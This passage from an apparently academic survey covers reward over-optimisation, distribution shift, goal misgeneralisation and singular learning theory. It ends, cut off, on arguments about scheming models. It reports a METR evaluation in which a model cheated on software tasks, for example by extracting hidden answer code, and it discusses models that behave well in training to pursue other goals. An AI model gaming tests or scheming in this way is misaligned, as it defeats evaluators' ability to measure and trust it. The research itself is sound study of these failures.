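In tasks with many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on which distributions it compares. The usual penalty compares the new policy's choices with the base policy's in each situation the new policy reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the estimated reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step made choices close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

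The table gives each method's median true reward over five training runs, using the penalty weight that worked best for that method. In the chat task, the true reward came from a larger reward model, and the two kinds of comparison are equivalent.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
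| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

The case for comparing occupancy is strong, particularly in the glucose task, but the case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. In the chat task, the two differed by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between KL runs. Choosing the best penalty weight also required the true reward, which developers do not normally have. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also proposes chi-squared, mainly on theoretical grounds, for methods that learn directly from preferences.

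Chi-squared has a clear advantage when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose, for example, that for every large t, one response in t³ from π₀ scores above t, and that these high scores are all errors. A policy could copy π₀ except that once in 100,000 times it gives a response that scores above a million. This raises its average score by about 10 or more and leaves its average quality almost unchanged. Its KL divergence from π₀ is only about 0.0003 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

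*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such policies exist for every heavy-tailed reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But the paper also proves that reducing β makes the true reward grow without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed and has no upper limit.

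Kwa and colleagues' tests of two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. In one test, they searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, they acknowledge that the errors are probably not independent of the true reward. In the example with the bad response, all the scores are between 0 and 1, so there is no heavy tail, but the only error is on the response with the lowest true reward.

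### Over-optimisation in experiments

*Reward over-optimisation* happens when further optimising an estimated reward lowers the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the policies' scores from the gold model.

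The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gains were close to

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N sampling, and
- d · (a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose it using results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data raised the gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons there was hardly any improvement. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, since policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score with or without it.

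Because the gold score falls, the errors in the estimated reward can't be just independent, normally distributed noise added to the true reward. If they were, optimisation would waste some effort on the noise, but the true reward would keep rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

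More recent work examines how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model it as choosing the best of many random draws. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If the true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

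σ · √(2 · min(B, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where B is the permitted KL divergence and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound implies that B should grow roughly as ln(pM). With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They measured the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling reached for each M. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in that score, ln M explained 99.0 per cent and M itself 57 per cent. The experiment therefore shows steeply diminishing returns, but for that model √(ln M) and ln M fit too similarly to tell which is right.

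The theory is better at explaining why the true reward stops rising than why it falls. In the proof, the estimated reward exactly equals the average true reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models are not calibrated this way. The experiments also didn't train policies or use human judges.

The decline does appear when developers train policies against newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies training on rubrics, lists of criteria for grading a response. In a medical task, the gold score on questions unlike those in training peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, although the training score had risen to 72 per cent. In a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

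*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more severe case in a model trained to answer legal questions. On 320 held-out questions, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The answers became longer and included more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 per cent at step 15 to 33 per cent by step 45 of 476, while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. If that figure is an average per token, as is common, the divergence for a whole answer would be far larger. The result is still a reason not to assume that a low KL reading means the policy is safe.

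Developers can also collect new judgements on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model on them, which improves its coverage of those responses. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. Gao and colleagues' successful prediction is a partial counterexample, but they needed the gold scores to fit their curve. The paper seems right that nobody can locate that point in advance without a trusted measure of the true reward. It does not establish that every small error eventually leads to disaster, because that depends on where the errors are.

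### A score that depends on how cheating counts

A fixed test can also stop measuring what its designers intended, even without a learned reward model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

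| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method gives the first figure, but METR considers none of the three robust. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the confidence intervals but not settle how to count the cheating. Discarding the attempts also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

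These results come from an evaluation, so they do not show what in the model's training led it to cheat. Training a model on the same tasks and rewarding every passing score would reinforce the cheating along with the real solutions. Developers can fix each flaw they notice, but AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* warns that this is likely to leave the flaws that are harder to detect. The paper lists as an open problem whether a theoretical model could predict if such fixes lead to increasingly complex exploits.

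## When later situations differ from training

Optimising a policy against a reward model causes a distribution shift, which Fluri and colleagues identify as the main reason an accurate reward model can still lead to high regret. Other shifts have external causes, such as moving a trained mouse to a building where the cheese is in a different place. We can't guarantee anything about the mouse's behaviour in the new building without an assumption about how that building relates to the old one.

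### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, stated such a premise for rules that answer yes or no. A learner has labelled examples from a *source* domain, such as one group's email marked as spam or not, and wants to classify examples from a *target* domain, such as a new user's email. If ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the expected errors of rule h in the two domains, every rule in the class H satisfies

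ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ.

The learner can estimate the source error ε_S(h) from its labelled data. D measures how much the inputs have changed. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in the source domain and how often they disagree in the target domain. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H achieves.

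Suppose every maze begins with a fork, and H contains two rules, "turn towards the cheese" and "turn towards the corner". The rules disagree in 0.5 per cent of training mazes and 50 per cent of mazes in the new building, so D is 0.495. Turning towards the cheese is always right in both places, so λ is 0. The bound for the corner rule is 0.005 + 0.495 + 0 = 0.5, which is exactly its error in the new building. The bound for the cheese rule is 0.495, even though its error there is 0, because D doesn't depend on which rule the learner has picked.

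The proof compares h with the rule h* that has the lowest total error. In the target domain, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That rate is at most D higher than in the source domain, where it is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Estimating D takes only unlabelled examples. The learner mixes inputs from the two domains and looks for the pair of rules whose disagreements best separate them. A change that affects no rule in H, such as a new wall colour, doesn't count. For most useful classes an exact search is computationally intractable, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate it. The estimate also needs a lot of data. With VC dimension d and m′ unlabelled examples from each domain, the bound gains an allowance of

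4 · √((2d · ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′),

which is still about 0.10 for d = 20, δ = 0.01 and a million examples from each domain.

No amount of unlabelled data can reveal λ. Suppose the cheese in the new building is poisoned, so the mouse should always turn away from it. The mazes look the same as before, but the cheese rule is now always wrong and the corner rule is wrong half the time. The corner rule now has the lowest total error, 0.005 + 0.5, so λ has risen from 0 to 0.505. Someone who sees only the mazes can't tell which value is right. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small, which is reasonable for spam because users mostly agree on what it is.

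A few labelled examples from the target domain help, because the learner can then minimise a weighted average of its training errors on the two domains, with weight w on the target. The same weighted average of the true errors differs from the true target error by at most (1 − w)(D + λ). The best w depends on D and on the amount of data from each domain. In a sentiment classification test, intermediate weights did better than using either domain alone or counting all examples equally.

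### Abstaining and testing

A learner can also decline to answer when its data do not settle the question. Suppose a drug is safe between two unknown doses, and recorded doses from 2 to 5 were safe while 1 and 6 were not. Every interval that fits these records gives the same answer except between 1 and 2 and between 5 and 6. A learner that abstains in those two gaps never makes a mistake, whatever doses people ask about later. But if every recorded dose was unsafe, a tiny safe interval could lie between any two of them, so this learner would abstain on every new dose in between.

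*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that avoids abstaining too often by also using the unlabelled test examples. If the true rule belongs to a class of finite VC dimension, the method guarantees a low error rate on the test examples and a low rate of abstention on examples from the training distribution. This holds even if an adversary chooses the test examples with full knowledge of the method. No such guarantee existed before, even for rules as simple as intervals.

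The guarantee does not limit how often the learner abstains in the new setting. If every training maze had its cheese in the corner, both turning rules fit the data. A learner that must avoid errors under either rule then has to abstain at half the forks in the new building. An agent that abstains also needs someone to take over. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues suggest a similar approach for neural networks, in which a system keeps many functions that fit the training data and defers to people when the functions disagree. They warn that requiring unanimity may make the system too cautious, while averaging the functions makes the result depend heavily on the prior.

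In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) instead test the new setting as a whole. The learner compares labelled training examples with unlabelled new ones, then either certifies a classifier for the new setting or rejects the setting. To prevent it from always rejecting, the definition requires the test to pass with high probability if the distribution of inputs has not changed. Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms and prove that their error guarantees are the best possible up to constant factors. However, the test may reject a harmless shift, which leaves the developer without a certified classifier.

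Neither method would notice the poisoned cheese. Both look for changes in the inputs, and here only the right answers have changed.

### Losing competence or pursuing the wrong goal

An error rate does not distinguish a mouse that gets lost in the new building from one that runs straight to an empty corner. Shah and colleagues show why the difference matters. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which does little harm. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed skilfully and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe its own rewards.

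Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training, but its behaviour achieves a different one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead compares whether a run is better explained by the agent pursuing some goal or by it following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid, this calculation gave a probability of 99.99 per cent that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 7 per cent for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation requires a prior over possible goals and quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

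The same work contains the first experiments designed to produce the failure. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced this failure. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and found that agents trained with a fixed coin earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, so they were probably hitting it by accident.

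"Run to the end" could mean either moving right or reaching the final wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times. Yet its *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose actions had therefore learned different proxies for the coin. In another test, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

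Other examples involved no change in where things were:

- Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and use shields against monsters, in episodes of 25 steps. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters. Agents trained on 100 steps did not.
- An agent that learned to chop trees became so good at it that it cleared the forest, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Its own growing skill had caused the shift.
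- Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, saw ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown variables, where it had to ask for the values. Given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?"

These experiments showed that the failure happens, but Shah and colleagues note that many were designed to produce it and so give little information about how common it is. A later paper on the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent came to seek the coin by continuing to learn in the changed levels without any reward information. Like the methods of Goldwasser and Klivans, this approach used unlabelled experience from the new setting.

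### Why average reward permits the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned these examples into a theorem. They call a maze *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one, as when the cheese is in the corner. A maze is *C-distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible value under the true goal by more than C.

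Suppose that values lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of training mazes and a larger share β of later mazes are C-distinguishing, and that the rest are non-distinguishing. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

- comes within ε of the best possible average value in training,
- is optimal for the proxy goal in the later mazes, and
- falls short of the best possible value there by more than βC.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every maze. This policy has zero loss in the non-distinguishing mazes and a loss of at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average loss is at most α.

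For example, the mouse that sits in the corner had an average regret of about 0.008 when 1 per cent of its training mazes were distinguishing. If training stops within ε = 0.01 of the optimum, it can produce this mouse, even though the mouse loses 0.82 in a building where every maze is distinguishing.

More precise training shrinks the problem gradually. With ε = 0.001, the mouse can still ignore the cheese in about 12 per cent of the distinguishing mazes, but no longer in all of them. In general, its average regret over the distinguishing mazes seen in training is at most ε/α, here 0.1. This bound helps less if the new building contains only the mazes in which the mouse fails.

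The theorem shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, not that it is likely. A mouse that always seeks the cheese also comes within ε of the optimum, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a corner-seeking mouse instead. In one experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cheese on a dish in most training mazes, so that "go to the dish" was the proxy goal. When the mouse's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, standard training often produced dish-seekers if mazes with the cheese and dish apart were rare. When the input encoded each position once, standard training was fairly robust even when such mazes were rare, although the theorem applies equally to both versions.

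### Training on the worst mazes

The alternative is to choose a policy by its worst case. *Minimax expected regret* means finding the policy π that minimises

max G(π; Λ), with the maximum over all distributions Λ of available mazes,

where G(π; Λ) is the average regret of π over Λ. (This is regret within an episode, not the cumulative regret of a learner over time.) We can picture an adversary who studies the policy and then picks the mazes where it loses most. If the mouse sits in the corner, the adversary moves the cheese.

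Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible value under every distribution of available mazes. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every maze. With ε = 0.01, this rules out the corner-seeking mouse, whose regret reaches 0.82, and the designers don't have to know what the proxy goal is. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best possible value under every distribution has worst-case regret of at most ε.

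The two theorems use the same ε, but it is much harder to reach in the second. An average regret of 0.01 allows complete failure in 1 per cent of mazes, while a worst-case regret of 0.01 allows it in none. The second theorem describes what successful training would achieve but doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

The adversary needs to maximise regret rather than simply minimise reward. An adversary that minimises reward can pick mazes where walls block off the cheese, and the mouse learns nothing from these. In one set of tests, about 80 per cent of the mazes such an adversary kept were blocked, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary training mazes. Regret in a blocked maze is zero, so a regret-maximising adversary gains nothing by choosing one.

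The guarantee weakens if the mouse cannot see everything relevant. If some mazes contain a choice between two identical doors, like the earlier one, the mouse can only guess, and its regret there is about 0.5. A policy with a regret of 0.5 in fully visible mazes then has the same worst-case regret as one that solves those mazes perfectly, so the objective does not favour the better policy. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes how learning stagnates once the adversary offers only choices like the two doors, and proposes a stricter objective that continues to improve the policy elsewhere.

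### How well it works in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and also trained with none. The last column gives the approximate share at which standard training, on randomly generated mazes, began to produce the intended behaviour.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
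|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10% |

They compared this with two kinds of regret-based training. Replay keeps a store of 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret and trains the mouse on them repeatedly. ACCEL, a more advanced method, also makes small changes to the stored mazes. Both methods estimate regret as how far the mouse's current average score in a maze falls below either its highest score there so far or the true optimum, which a graph algorithm can compute for these small mazes.

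With 1 per cent distinguishing mazes, every regret-based method produced cheese-seekers in the corner task. ACCEL with the true optimum succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000. At that share, only about 16 of the roughly 1.6 million mazes sampled in 200 million steps of standard training are distinguishing, but replay and ACCEL can return to such a maze many times. In the dish task, 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million, although a regret-based run of 200 million steps took about twice as long as a standard run of the same length.

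Every method except ACCEL with the true optimum stopped working when distinguishing mazes were rare enough. In the keys task, ACCEL did worse than standard training when it had to estimate the best score from experience. Chests are scarce in that task's distinguishing mazes, so the mouse rarely gets a high score by chance, and the method underestimates how much better the mouse could do. With no distinguishing mazes at all, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, some mice reached it in most positions but not all.

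### What regret-based training takes for granted

The method depends first on a strong adversary. If the regret on the adversary's mazes is η below the highest possible, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible score, which a program can compute for a small maze but nobody knows for a task such as managing a company. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding situations with high regret. That seems plausible, but in the keys task a more flexible adversary with a biased estimate of regret did worse than a simple one.

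The reward must also be correct in the rare mazes. Suppose the cheese detector mistakes a yellow toy for cheese, and the toy appears in one maze in 10,000. Under standard training this error hardly matters. A regret-maximising adversary would select those mazes, because the mouse misses a reward whenever it ignores the toy, and training on them would teach the mouse to fetch toys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases. This is a serious difficulty for learned rewards, which are least reliable in such cases.

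Finally, the generator or the edits must produce mazes that separate the two goals, though the designers need not recognise these mazes. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book Alice's meetings with friends in restaurants. Its designers could have included a pandemic in its training only if they had thought of one, and many other conditions also stay fixed during training. If every maze available before release has its cheese in the corner, a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker both have zero regret in all of them, so the adversary cannot separate them. Which one training produces then depends on the learner's inductive bias.

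## Which goal is learned when several fit the training data

When a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse do equally well in every training maze, a generalisation bound that holds for every policy in the class gives both the same guarantee. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no rule for choosing between them can be right in every possible task. Which goal an agent learns therefore depends on its inductive bias. Some researchers try to measure this bias by training many agents, and others try to derive it from the mathematics of neural networks.

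### What small maze agents came to prefer

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 by 8 cells. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations of three colours and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second object. This gave 12 + 12 · 8 = 108 agents.

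These agents never saw two objects at once in training, so their rewards did not determine whether an agent trained on red crosses should prefer a blue cross or a red ring. Brown and Young tested which objects the agents preferred by putting two in a maze. Their 24 test objects, some with a new colour or shape, form 276 pairs, and each agent made 100 attempts at each pair.

The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young used the Bradley–Terry formula to score each object from three quarters of an agent's pairs. In 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which trained with an unrewarded distractor in the maze. An agent's choices on some pairs therefore predict its choices on others, but the scores need not correspond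 to anything inside the network.

Among the 108 agents, shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red things to diamonds.

Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent that had already learned to seek red things valued crosses much less after training on red crosses than an agent that started from scratch. The order of the stages therefore made little difference unless the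 goals shared a feature.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them:

1. The ten numbers determine a value for each of the four colours and six shapes. An object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
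2. When objects a and b are both present, the agent reaches a first with probability exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
3. Each training stage consists of 100 steps that adjust the numbers to increase p + τ · h(p), where p is the probability of reaching the goal and h(p) = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p). The second term is largest at p = ½ and keeps p from approaching 1.
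4. The second stage starts from the numbers that the first stage produced.
5. An outer loop compares the predicted choices with the real ones and adjusts 57 constants, which are the same for every agent. Of these, 55 describe how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the others.

If there is no distractor and the simulation converges, the goal's value always ends at 1/τ. Training on a goal with current value v changes the value of feature j by

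(1/τ − v) · M(j, goal) / M(goal, goal),

where M is a measure of similarity calculated from the 55 constants. A feature therefore gains more if it resembles the goal, and less if the agent already values the goal for other reasons. Brown and Young's fitted constants, with τ = 0.698, give these values:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 |
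| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 |

The value of a colour cannot be compared with the value of a shape, because adding 1 to every colour's value and subtracting 1 from every shape's value would leave every object's value unchanged.

The values in the table reproduce the findings about persistence and order. After training on red diamonds, an agent already gives red crosses a value of −0.04, compared with −1.38 for an untrained agent. The second stage therefore adds less value, and part of that goes to "red". As a result, "cross" ends at 0.28 instead of 1.63, while "diamond" keeps nearly all its value. Given a choice between a blue cross and a blue diamond, the model predicts that an agent trained in this order will pick the cross 39 per cent of the time. If the stages are reversed, the prediction is 73 per cent.

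Brown and Young tested the method on training histories they had left out of the fitting. The next table gives the average KL divergence between the actual and predicted choices, so lower is better.

| Method | Histories left out at random | Fitted to one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, with no effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
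| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

For comparison, fitting separate scores for every object and every agent directly to the choices being explained still leaves a divergence of 0.092. On the histories used for fitting, latent policy gradients identified the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of pairs, or 79.0 per cent when Brown and Young excluded attempts that reached neither object.

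The last stage of training alone is not enough to predict which goal an agent learns. Ignoring the order of the stages makes predictions only slightly worse on average, so order effects are real but explain a small part of the differences between agents.

The method has so far worked in one kind of maze, with one network design, one training algorithm, at most two stages and one random seed per training history. The preference for shape over colour is a known tendency of convolutional networks, which Brown and Young used, and other designs may not share it. A harder problem for larger systems is that someone must list the relevant features in advance. Every goal in these mazes is a colour and a shape, but nobody has a comparable list of features for the goals a language model might acquire.

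### How simplicity can beat accuracy

The 57 constants describe an inductive bias but don't explain where it comes from. *Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, derives a bias from the way a network's loss depends on its weights. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this bias matters for alignment because two networks can have the same training loss but compute their answers quite differently.

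The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. After n examples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−n · L(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on the examples, measured as a negative log-probability. The total probability of a solution therefore depends on its loss and on how many nearby settings do almost equally well.

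Suppose a solution has a single weight, and moving this weight a distance w from its best value raises the loss by w². The settings that raise the loss by no more than 1/n lie within 1/√n of the best value, so they form an interval of length 2 · n^(−½). If the loss rises by w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2 · n^(−¼). For n = 10,000, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. In general, the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks roughly as n^(−λ), where λ is the *local learning coefficient*. (This λ has nothing to do with the λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.)

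We can think of λ as half the number of weights that have to be set precisely. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. Neural networks are *singular*, meaning some combinations of weights can change without affecting the output, which makes λ smaller. For instance, if the loss depends only on the sum of two weights, λ is ½ instead of 1.

Multiplying exp(−nL) by n^(−λ) and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's *free-energy formula*:

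F ≈ n · L + λ · ln n.

The solution with the lowest F gets most of the probability. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as ln n, so a simple solution can be the most probable while data are scarce and become less probable than a more accurate one as n grows.

Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 10. The two have equal free energy when 0.001 · n = 10 · ln n, or

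n / ln n = 10 / 0.001 = 10,000,

which gives n ≈ 117,000. The change is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in F. Ignoring smaller terms, the simple solution is nearly 4 million times as probable at 100,000 examples, and the accurate one is about 200,000 times as probable at 130,000.

If the two solutions have exactly the same loss, as the two mice do, the switch never happens. The simpler solution is then favoured by a factor of n raised to the power of the difference in λ. If that difference is 1, the factor is 10,000 after 10,000 examples, and more data of the same kind increase it. This helps only if the intended goal is the simpler one for the network to represent. A corner that never moves probably takes less precision to represent than cheese that the mouse has to locate.

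Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a developer who trains a model on thousands of pages of rules. Even if only the intended behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss, the model can instead learn a simple rule of thumb that satisfies most of the rules, for any realistic amount of training data n.

### Does actual training behave this way?

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights, and nobody has proved that it favours the solutions a Bayesian learner would. Proponents conjecture that t steps of training resemble a Bayesian learner with n examples, where n grows with t. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks similar to language models learned to solve regression problems. During training, the networks first approached a solution that generalised, then moved to one that had memorised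 the training problems and had a higher estimated λ. The conjecture predicts this order, although here the simpler, generalising solution was the one people would want.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents. Here n counts runs, and regret replaces loss. Data from older versions of the policy get a weight that corrects for how likely the new policy would be to act the same way. The theorem requires that no run can do better than the best expected result from its starting position. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the class of policies contains an optimal one, but a run that beats the best expected result by luck would violate it.

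They tested the prediction in a simpler version of the cheese-in-the-corner task, with no inner walls. This version has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly. In the main tests, the cheese was in the corner in 40 per cent of mazes and in a random place in the rest. The policy stayed nearly the same for long periods and then changed quickly. The table gives the estimates of λ for 25 trained networks.

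| Phase | Behaviour | Mean λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Goes to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

At each transition, the regret fell and λ rose. In one run, stopping after 2,000 training steps would have produced a mouse that sought the corner, even though the training mazes clearly rewarded seeking the cheese. With other settings, some mice skipped phase 2. Late in phase 3, λ gradually fell while the behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that the network was finding a simpler way to represent the same policy.

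These results agree with the theory, but many accounts of learning predict that simple behaviour comes first. Elliott and colleagues also found that agents with a higher discount factor took longer to reach phase 2. According to the theory, the higher discount factor makes the difference in regret smaller, which delays the switch. An ordinary account of gradient descent would predict the same delay, because a smaller difference in regret usually means weaker gradients. A more demanding test would check whether the transitions happen at the n that the formula gives, but that requires knowing how n relates to training steps.

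Another difficulty is that the formula depends on the reward's scale. Doubling every reward leaves the best policies unchanged but halves the value of n/ln n at which the formula predicts the switch. Prediction tasks avoid this problem because probability theory fixes the scale of the loss. The formula also needs an extra condition at solutions that are only locally best, such as the corner-seeking phases, and Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that this condition has to be checked case by case.

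Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss a broader criticism, that trial and error has served developers well so far and a full theory may be out of reach. They reply that engineers built steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics once higher pressures began to cause fatal accidents. The comparison supports looking for a theory of generalisation, but gives no particular reason to think that singular learning theory is the right one.

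### Does training favour deceptive goals?

Some writers use counting or simplicity to argue that training will tend to produce a *schemer*, a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue other goals later. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise the version in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*. Its premises are roughly these:

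1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since good behaviour in training serves them all.
3. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high reward.
4. Other things being equal, training is more likely to select a kind of model that is more numerous.

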